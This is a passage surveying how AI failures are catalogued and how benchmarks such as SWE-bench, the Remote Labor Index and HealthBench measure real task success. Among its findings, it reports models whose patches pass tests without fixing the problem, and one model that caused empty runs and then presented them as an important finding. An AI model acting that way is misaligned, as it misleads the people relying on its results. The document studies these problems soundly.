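A short list that cannot express every possible criterion may still account for nearly all the failures people meet, if those failures repeat a few patterns. To find out whether they do, several groups have collected thousands of failures and sorted them into kinds.

### Catalogues of observed failures

The broadest catalogue is ErrorAtlas, from *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026). It is based on a sample of roughly 7,000 failures, about 10% of those by 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. A language model compared each wrong answer with a reference answer or with other models' correct answers, where these existed, and wrote a short label for the first major error. It then grouped the labels into categories, which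 it revised as it processed more. The final list has 17 categories. The table shows the six largest and their shares on three difficult reasoning benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH).

| Category | All 35 datasets | Three reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
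| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | under 0.1% |

The first five categories make up 53.6% of failures across all the datasets and 82% on the three benchmarks, so failures are apparently more concentrated when the tasks are alike. The percentages in the first column are probably averages over datasets. They can't be simple shares of the 7,049 failures analysed, because 9.1% would then be about 640 logical errors, and the three benchmarks alone have 947. The models include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

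Programming errors are even more concentrated. In *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran 14 models ten times each on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The best model solved 63% of the problems. The group collected 12,837 errors and sorted them by the error type Python reported. Two of the 14 types, AssertionError and NameError, accounted for 86.35% of the errors.

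Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 for systems in which several models work together. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) count fewer than 20 recurring kinds of failure across that study and another on agents that use tools. They also cite a collection of 304,865 errors on mathematical word problems, which they describe as having 15 to 20 categories.

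That collection is more than 40 times as large as the ErrorAtlas sample but has about as many categories. Failures may repeat that much, but people who make lists may also stop at about 20 entries because longer lists are hard to use. For ErrorAtlas, the instructions to the model allowed at most 25 categories, each with up to 25 subcategories, which could each have up to 25 of their own. That allows 15,625 categories at the lowest level, more than twice the number of failures in the sample. The 17 categories in ErrorAtlas are those at the broadest level.

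The coarse categories are fairly stable. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the process with a 15% sample and a reworded prompt, the two lists had an 88% match. A 5% sample and a smaller model recovered only 52% of the original list, but this included eight of the ten most common categories. Labels for individual failures are less reliable. The group checked 100 failures by hand after rewording the prompt, and in 25 the new label described a different error.

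### What the largest categories leave open

Python reports an AssertionError when a statement that should be true is false. On HumanEval, this happens when the program gives a wrong result in a test or the model wrote an empty function. A program that misread the problem and one that rounded a number incorrectly can therefore produce the same error. The category covers 64% of the failures because it is task-dependent, with each problem's own tests determining what counts as a wrong result.

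NameError is more informative. It means the program used a name that Python couldn't find, for example because the model failed to import a module or called a function by the wrong name. It also occurs when the model wrote nothing.

Wen and colleagues traced the 14 types of error to 19 causes and looked for causes that a simple rule could repair without understanding the problem. The three they found were missing imports, inconsistent indentation, and extra code cut off at the length limit. Failed tests met none of their conditions for a simple repair. Their tool for the three causes fixed 17.1% of the errors, so the fact that two labels cover 86% of failures does not mean that two repairs would fix that many.

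The two largest categories in ErrorAtlas are also task-dependent. In one example, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains. The model correctly named the active ingredient, tolcapone, and explained what the drug is for. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so ErrorAtlas recorded the response as missing a required element. The name of the active ingredient would be enough for many people who ask that question, but not for someone who has to avoid lactose, which is one of the inactive ingredients.

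The dull parody about the bookcase would fit the same category, since the missing element is a joke. Many of the observed failures that these short catalogues cover fall into task-dependent categories like this one.

### No finite set of fixes for every use

Arbuzov and colleagues use the catalogues to ask how many fixes a developer needs. A fix, or "intervention", might be a code interpreter that does the model's arithmetic, or a filter that prevents output in the wrong format. A fix covers a kind of failure if it brings its error rate below some tolerance *ε*. Two failures count as different kinds only if they need different fixes.

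Their Proposition 1 concerns use with no limits on the tasks, tools or standards. It assumes an endless sequence of failures in which any finite set of fixes that covers all the earlier failures misses the next one. A finite set that covered every failure would therefore also miss one, which is a contradiction, so no such set exists.

This assumption is too strong. If the new failure had a fix, a developer could add it to the fixes for the earlier failures and get a finite set that covers them all. The assumption rules this out, so unless fixes interfere with one another, it can hold only if some failure in the sequence has no fix. A better assumption is that there are infinitely many kinds of failure and that each fix covers only finitely many. Any finite set of fixes would then leave some kinds uncovered, even if every kind had a fix.

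Even the weaker assumption may be false. Users can ask for texts of exactly 150 words, exactly 151 words and so on without end, but one word counter handles all these requests. Showing each draft to the user and asking what is wrong might handle a much wider range, just as one task-dependent category can cover every task. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that unlimited use produces endless kinds of failure. They intend the proposition as a warning against assuming a finite set will be enough.

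The proposition also concerns the worst case, because it requires a low error rate for every kind of failure, however rare. But infinitely many rare kinds may add little to the overall failure rate, just as a model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still fail very rarely. If the 99 most common kinds make up 99% of failures and a model fails in 5% of its outputs, fixing those 99 kinds leaves one failure in 2,000 outputs. Most people would hardly notice the remaining failures unless these were very harmful or their own work consisted mainly of the unusual requests that cause them.

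### How many fixes one deployment needs

Arbuzov and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for a single *deployment*, such as a system that reviews contracts from one jurisdiction. They define a deployment as having fixed types of input and output, users, sources of information, policies, workflow length and time window. It also has a fixed evaluator, or standard of acceptance. If any of these changes enough to produce new kinds of failure, it becomes a different deployment.

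Fixing the evaluator settles what counts as correct before the analysis begins. The two people who wanted different Hemingway parodies would need two deployments, even if they sent the same words to the same model. A general assistant whose users each have their own standards is not a single deployment in this sense.

Within one deployment, Arbuzov and colleagues rank the kinds of failure from most to least common. If there are *C* kinds, they assume that the *m* most common ones account for a share

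*F*(*m*) = ln *m* / ln *C*

of the errors, where *m* is at least 2. For *C* = 17, the top five kinds cover ln 5 / ln 17, or about 57%. The actual figure in ErrorAtlas is 53.6%, so the formula is slightly optimistic here.

They apply this formula to *hard decisions*, the small share of points in an output where the model is especially likely to go wrong. Let *e* be the error rate at these points. If the fixes for the top *m* kinds work perfectly, the remaining error rate is (1 − *F*(*m*))*e*. For this to be at most *ε*, the formula requires

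*m* ≥ *C*^(1 − *ε*/*e*).

If the error rate *e* is 20% and the target is 5%, the fixes must remove three quarters of the errors. Since 17^0.75 is about 8.4, nine fixes are enough. Nine are also needed using the actual shares in ErrorAtlas, where the eight largest categories cover 74.1% of errors and the nine largest cover 79.1%. On the three reasoning benchmarks, the four largest categories cover 76%.

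Even with an error rate of 5% per hard decision, a model that makes ten hard decisions in an answer gets all of them right only about 60% of the time. Raising this to 90% means cutting the error rate to about 1% per decision, which, according to the formula, requires fixing 15 of the 17 kinds of failure. A target of 99% requires fixing all 17. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that strict targets for whole answers push developers towards covering the full list, and that errors outside the hard decisions may make such targets unreachable.

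The calculation also assumes that removing a kind of error removes the failures attributed to it. But one output can have several errors, and both ErrorAtlas and the HumanEval counts record only the first. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a program failed because of an unclosed bracket, failed again because of a type error after they closed it, and passed the tests only after a second correction.

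Some kinds of failure may have no complete fix. Arbuzov and colleagues found published fixes that address 13 of the 17 ErrorAtlas categories. The remaining failures include some unjustified refusals, misread instructions that a clarifying question doesn't resolve, difficulty breaking down a problem, and cases where the user wanted something different. The researchers describe these as failures in choosing what to do. Misread instructions are the second-largest category in ErrorAtlas, so a developer who chose the nine largest categories would rely on at least one partial fix.

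### How fast new kinds turn up

The results for one deployment depend on three assumptions that Arbuzov and colleagues state, including the formula for *F*(*m*), which they call a planning approximation. They also assume that the number of kinds of failure in a deployment is finite or has a practical limit. They support this with evidence that models behave differently in different fields, but that doesn't show how many kinds of failure each field has.

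The remaining assumption is that after *T* observed failures, developers will have found at most *A* + *σ* ln *T* kinds of failure, where *A* and *σ* depend on the deployment. If they find new kinds as fast as this limit allows, finding *q* more requires observing e^(*q*/*σ*) times as many failures. Arbuzov and colleagues use *σ* = 1.85, so five more kinds would require about 15 times as many failures, and ten more about 220 times as many.

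They obtained 1.85 by setting *A* to zero and dividing the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas by the logarithm of 10,000, their minimum figure for the number of failures behind it. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed 7,049 failures, which would make *σ* about 1.92 and reduce the factor of 15 to 13.5. This correction hardly matters, but other choices matter a lot. The code study gives the low end of their range, 0.87, if it has eight categories. At that value, five more kinds would require over 300 times as many failures. (Wen and colleagues actually list 14 types and 19 causes.)

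A different growth law gives a much smaller factor. Under *Heaps' law*, the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. Arbuzov and colleagues consider applying this law to kinds of failure, with a rough exponent between 0.24 and 0.32. Finding 22 kinds instead of 17 would then take only two to three times as many failures.

The available data don't show which of these laws holds, because each catalogue gives the number of kinds for only one sample size. Arbuzov and colleagues propose drawing samples of different sizes from the failures of one deployment and plotting the number of kinds in each. They know of no such published plot for language models. The ErrorAtlas reruns used samples of 5%, 10% and 15%, but the model or the prompt also changed, so their results can't be used for this plot.

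### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A developer can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear without knowing the growth law. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the total number of failures. If 1,000 failures include 20 such kinds, about 2% of future failures should be of a kind not yet seen.

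To see why, imagine that one of the 1,000 failures, picked at random, arrived last. It would have been the first of its kind only if no other failure in the sample was of that kind. This is true of 20 of the 1,000, so the chance is 2%. The next failure should have about the same chance of being a new kind, provided it comes from the same source as the others.

The estimate suits frequency coverage because it gives the share of failures that a list will miss. It doesn't give the number of missing kinds, since the unseen 2% of failures could belong to one kind or to thousands.

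In Wen and colleagues' data, only one of the 14 error types, NotImplementedError, appears just once among the 12,837 errors. This suggests that fewer than one in 10,000 further errors would be a new type. But the errors come from repeated attempts at the same 164 problems, so the estimate applies only to more attempts at those problems by similar models. Programs that handle files or connect to the internet could easily produce other types.

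The estimate also depends on how finely people divide failures into kinds. If every failure gets its own description, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. If all 1,000 failures go into one category, "not what the user wanted", the estimate is zero. A list can therefore seem complete only because its categories are broad.

Catalogues that leave out rare kinds of failure can't supply the number needed for the estimate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left rare or uninformative categories out of ErrorAtlas. They report that it covers 95.2% of the failures they analysed, so nearly 5% fell outside it even in the sample they used to build it.

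### How lists of harms have grown

Lists of harms can grow without any new failures, because people also add risks that they only anticipate. The AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks, is an example. Slattery and colleagues began with a 2022 version of the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 more specific risks. They tried to sort the risks from other frameworks into it, and kept changing the categories until every relevant risk fit.

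The risks that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on their security, and competition between developers or weak governance. The current taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database began with 43 frameworks and similar documents found in the original search, and recommendations from experts added 22 by March 2025 and another nine by December 2025. These 74 documents contain 1,725 risks, many of which overlap.

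No framework covers all 24 subdomains. The median is eight, and the range is one to 20. The 2022 taxonomy used as the starting point covers 13, and the two MLCommons papers, by Vidgen and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, cover six each. These low figures are not necessarily faults, since a test of chatbot responses need not cover the environmental impact of data centres. But anyone who treated one of these lists as complete would miss many risks.

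Some gaps reflect changes in the technology. Only five frameworks include risks from interactions between several AI systems, and all five date from 2024 or 2025, when developers were building more systems that interact. Other risks are old but rarely listed. Only two frameworks include the welfare and rights of AI systems, and one of them dates from 2016.

Slattery and colleagues revised the current taxonomy until it fit the risks in the database, so a stronger test would be to count how many risks in newly published frameworks need a new category. The researchers note that they haven't tested whether people outside the team would sort new risks the same way. The database doesn't record how likely each risk is, so it can't show what share of actual harms any of the lists would cover.

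One of the 24 subdomains, "lack of capability or robustness", depends on the task because it covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively. More than half of the frameworks include a risk of this kind.

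## Passing a benchmark and doing the task

Most of the failures in these catalogues are answers that a benchmark's grader marked wrong. Users might have accepted some of those and rejected some answers that the grader marked right.

In psychology, a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose an automatic grader accepts a Hemingway parody that the user rejects. The grader may have left out one of the user's criteria, perhaps by checking for length and a bookcase but not for humour. It may include humour but measure it badly, for instance by counting exclamation marks. Or the user and whoever set the standard may find different things funny, in which case no single verdict could suit them both. A better humour detector would help only with the second problem, so it helps to know which one caused the disagreement.

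### Turning bug reports into a benchmark

Programming seems a good place to start, because a computer can run a program and check the result. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a project's code and a report of a problem, and must write a change to the code, called a *patch*, that fixes the problem. The patch must pass tests that failed before a human programmer fixed the problem and passed afterwards. It must also pass tests that passed all along, which check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model doesn't see any of these tests.

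The category "doesn't solve the problem" depends on the task, and each task defines it with its own tests. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers checked whether 1,699 tasks had suitable tests and clear descriptions, with three developers reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much.

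In one task, a user had noticed that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the test, a patch had to display a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. A model could fix the function sensibly and still fail, so the test was a poor measure of whether a patch solved the problem.

OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and picked 500 of the rest for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It discarded a task if even one of the three developers had a serious objection, so some discarded tasks were probably fine. The best score for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, rose from 16% to 33.2%. The new set contains more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that unfair tests had lowered them.

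Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were still faulty. About 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. They also point out that the selection favours clearly described problems with unambiguous solutions, and engineers often don't get such problems. OpenAI therefore improved the measurement partly by dropping tasks whose criteria were unclear, which would also have excluded a request for a Hemingway parody.

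### What the maintainers would accept

The *maintainers* of an open-source project decide which changes to "merge", or add to its code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the test results. It recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest.

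The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to check whether good work was failing the tests. The maintainers found that it was on only one of the 27 tasks those patches covered, although METR hadn't chosen the patches at random. In its main analysis, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

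The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them whether a human or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the score for human-quality work and divided the models' scores by it. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

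On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures reveal the averages behind them. If *A* is the test score and *M* is the share of tasks on which the maintainers accepted the patch, then

*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives *A* ≈ 58% and *M* ≈ 23%. The adjustment raises the 23% to about 33%.

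The same figures limit how much of the gap could come from disagreement between judges. The human patches had all been approved and merged, but the maintainers in the study rejected about a third of them. If they were equally strict with the models' patches, such disagreement would account for about 11 of the 35 points and leave 24 to explain. This split is rough because the sample had only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

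The maintainers also rated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to something they would merge. The human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters that maintainers disagree about. METR repeated the comparison more leniently, counting any patch rated at least 80% as a success. The models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so disagreement over such details doesn't explain most of the gap.

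The reasons for rejection point to the other two explanations. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The tests don't check code quality, so the benchmark left out a criterion. Maintainers rejected other patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the code. The tests are supposed to catch both faults, so the benchmark included these criteria but measured them badly.

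The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved patch quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

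METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
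| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests, but the maintainers ranked them in the opposite order. That reversal may be chance, since METR warns that the estimates are unstable when most tasks are short. The overall drop in scores from the tests to maintainer review is much less likely to be chance. METR is less sure whether the gap is widening. Scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under review than on the tests, but most of that difference disappears when only models that were the best available at release are compared.

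These results don't show that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt at each task and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the problems with quality. If so, telling the model about the missing criterion is part of the remedy. The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them not to object to patches that lacked their own tests, which favoured the models.

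METR ran a similar comparison in 2025, with one model and 18 tasks, but its own staff did the reviewing. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the results aren't directly comparable. The newest model in the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

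### Faults in both directions

In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it no longer relied on SWE-bench Verified. According to the summary in *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), the benchmark had badly designed tests and suffered from *contamination*, meaning models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

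OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered these tasks. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would have gone unnoticed.

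The faults were mainly of four types. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt never mentions, so they reject work that does what was asked. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. These three faults make models look worse than they are. Low-coverage tests make models look better than they are, because they check too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete work.

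Strict tests and low-coverage tests both measure performance badly. An underspecified prompt is a different problem, because the grader applies a criterion that the request leaves out. METR's maintainers found the reverse, since they cared about code quality, which the grader didn't check.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a benchmark's total score even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If, out of 100 patches, strict tests reject ten good ones and low-coverage tests accept ten bad ones, the overall score is right but 20 verdicts are wrong. These errors might not matter for comparing models, but they would matter to someone using the verdicts to decide which patches to merge.

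In their reviews, the engineers and the agents often disagreed about what was wrong with a task. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. Agents that miss this fault will tend to overlook cases where a benchmark overstates the models' ability.

If the audit is right that 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore pass at least a third of the broken tasks. It may be benefiting from low-coverage tests, guessing unstated requirements correctly or remembering the original solutions. Broken tasks can account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, even if the first models failed all of them and the latest passed them all. At least 27 points must come from sound tasks, which is a large improvement in eight months unless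 contamination explains it.

### Asking people to judge the whole job

Another approach is to give a model a complete piece of paid work and ask people whether a client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, does this with real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200.

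Human evaluators compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The model's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, delivered as a 3D model with realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the attempt by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as much better than those of earlier models, but still unprofessional because of the crude prongs holding the stone. A test for the cut of the stone would be easy to write, but few people would think to test the prongs until they had seen bad ones.

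When the index came out, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By mid-2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Models can evidently improve quickly at work that nobody has reduced to automatic tests.

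This kind of grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The developers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. But with newer models, it accepted 45 of Claude Opus 4.8's 240 projects (18.8%), while people accepted 20 (8.3%). For GPT-5.5, the rates were 17.9% and 6.3%.

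The judge and the human evaluators were supposed to apply the same standard, so this looks like bad measurement. The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's limited skill with professional software. In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which nobody could discover without opening the 3D file. The judge still ranked the AI models almost as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Its scores had good predictive coverage for comparing models, but they were useless for estimating how much of the work a client would accept.

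OpenAI's GDPval, another benchmark of economically valuable work, also has an automated grader. The Center for AI Safety notes that this grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. This comparison helps separate two of the explanations, because disagreement among experts limits how well any grader can match them, so only the five-point gap counts against this one. GDPval is less useful for the newest models. The news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

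A benchmark graded by humans can still differ from a job. The evaluators for the Remote Labor Index stand in for the client, and a different client might have liked the ring. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they conclude that high scores would not mean a model could do a whole profession's work. Finding out what a client wants is often part of the job, and a task that comes with a clear brief leaves out much of that work.

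The choice of tasks also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official classification of occupations. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out fields such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A software company that went by the overall result could choose the wrong model, even if every grade was correct.

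How long a job takes a person also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for a model. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success rates don't fall as projects take humans longer, and may even rise slightly. Models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A time horizon like METR's may therefore be a useful summary for programming but not for freelance work in general.

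### Most of the criteria, none of the tasks

A grader can apply the right criteria correctly and still produce a misleading score. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Yet for every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

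None of the three explanations is needed here. The employer graded the work by its own criteria. The average doesn't show how the successes were distributed. A model that met every criterion on 65% of the tasks and none on the rest would also score 65%, and Epoch could have handed over most of the work to it. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria. They did better at clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models it was studying.

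Epoch had also removed one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. The models failed every remaining task, but this is less striking because Epoch had already removed one they could do reliably.

In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the standard for employees. Like the single factor that explains most of the variation in benchmark scores, such an index can rank models, but an employer also has to know whether the best one is good enough.

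## Writing separate criteria for each task

Epoch AI graded models by the standards it would apply to its own staff. Other groups do something similar on a much larger scale by having experts write a separate *rubric* for each task. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points attached, that a person or a model uses to grade an output. This removes the need for a single list that suits every task, but experts still have to work out suitable criteria for each one.

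One argument for giving up the fixed list is theoretical. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some objective has zero correlation with the scores. For example, suppose that half of the outputs with each category profile are acceptable to a user. Knowing an output's profile then doesn't help predict whether the user will accept it, so the list lacks even predictive coverage.

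Chen and colleagues conclude that criteria have to vary with the task. But the same argument applies to a list written for one task if the user's standard happens to split the cases in every profile in half. Separate criteria help only if whoever writes them knows something about what the user wants.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each ending with a message that a model has to answer. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, a total of 48,562 according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

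Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The score is a response's total points divided by the sum of the positive points available, and a negative result counts as zero.

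In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how this works by grading their own medical assistant's response to a case of haemophilia. The patient's joint was still bleeding after treatment, and their blood pressure was falling.

| Criterion | Points | Did the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | 10 | No |
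| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | 7 | Yes |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | 8 | No |

The response gets −3 out of a possible 25, so its score is zero. A response that said only "call the emergency team" would have scored 10 out of 25, or 40%. The first two criteria could apply to many emergencies, but the last makes sense only for a patient whose blood doesn't clot properly.

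Most HealthBench criteria apply to just one conversation, but 34 are shared across many. The shared criteria describe behaviour on which a panel of physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and responding well to uncertainty, according to *RubricsTree* (2026). Agnoli and colleagues used 3,474 of the conversations to test the AI summaries in Google's search results. Of the 41,180 criteria attached to these conversations, 35,028 (85%) were specific to one conversation, and the other 6,152 were repeated uses of the 34 shared criteria. The average conversation therefore had about ten criteria of its own and fewer than two shared ones.

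HealthBench also puts every criterion under one of five headings: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. These five can cover every criterion because what some of them require depends on the task. For example, a physician must decide what a complete answer to a question contains before anyone can judge completeness. Google's summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. A fixed category for false medical claims would have missed most of what the physicians found lacking.

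Physicians can agree on a criterion and still disagree about whether a response meets it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made using the 34 shared criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 30% for responses that might need to ask for more information, and 25.8% for emergency referrals. When Agnoli and colleagues checked 3,000 graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another. This agreement makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable substitute for a physician, but doesn't show which physician was right.

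The criteria can also conflict with medical guidelines. *Position* (2026) compares the guidelines with the 1,135 criteria of a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. It finds that the guidelines support 881 criteria, contain no information on 67, and contradict 28. An experienced physician may have good reasons to depart from a guideline, but a model that followed the guideline would lose points in those 28 cases. A language model made the comparisons, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

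### How many criteria are new

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has rubrics for 65 open questions about AI research, such as how to stop models overlooking key information in long texts. A language model first extracted ideas from discussion records, papers and expert opinions. For each question, one AI researcher then turned these ideas into weighted criteria and another reviewed them. The 65 questions have 931 criteria in total, an average of 14.3 each, according to *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). This total is 27 times the number of pathologies on Tembine's list.

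Rao and Callison-Burch also had two language models use these criteria to grade answers from three research systems. The two graders disagreed on 21.5% of the verdicts overall. The rate was 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. Writing a criterion down seems to do less to prevent disagreement when applying it takes more judgement.

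These counts don't prove that each task needs new criteria, because the experts were writing a separate rubric for each task. They might have produced hundreds of criteria even if 50 general ones would have been enough, and other researchers have since tried to reduce HealthBench to 29. A somewhat better test is the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which has 2,500 medical cases from China with 30 criteria each. The physicians who wrote the criteria could draw on a shared bank of 73. Even so, about 42% of the 75,000 entries are criteria used in only one case, and about 60% are criteria used in 20 or fewer. Some of these may be the same criterion in different words, but many name a particular drug, dose or laboratory threshold.

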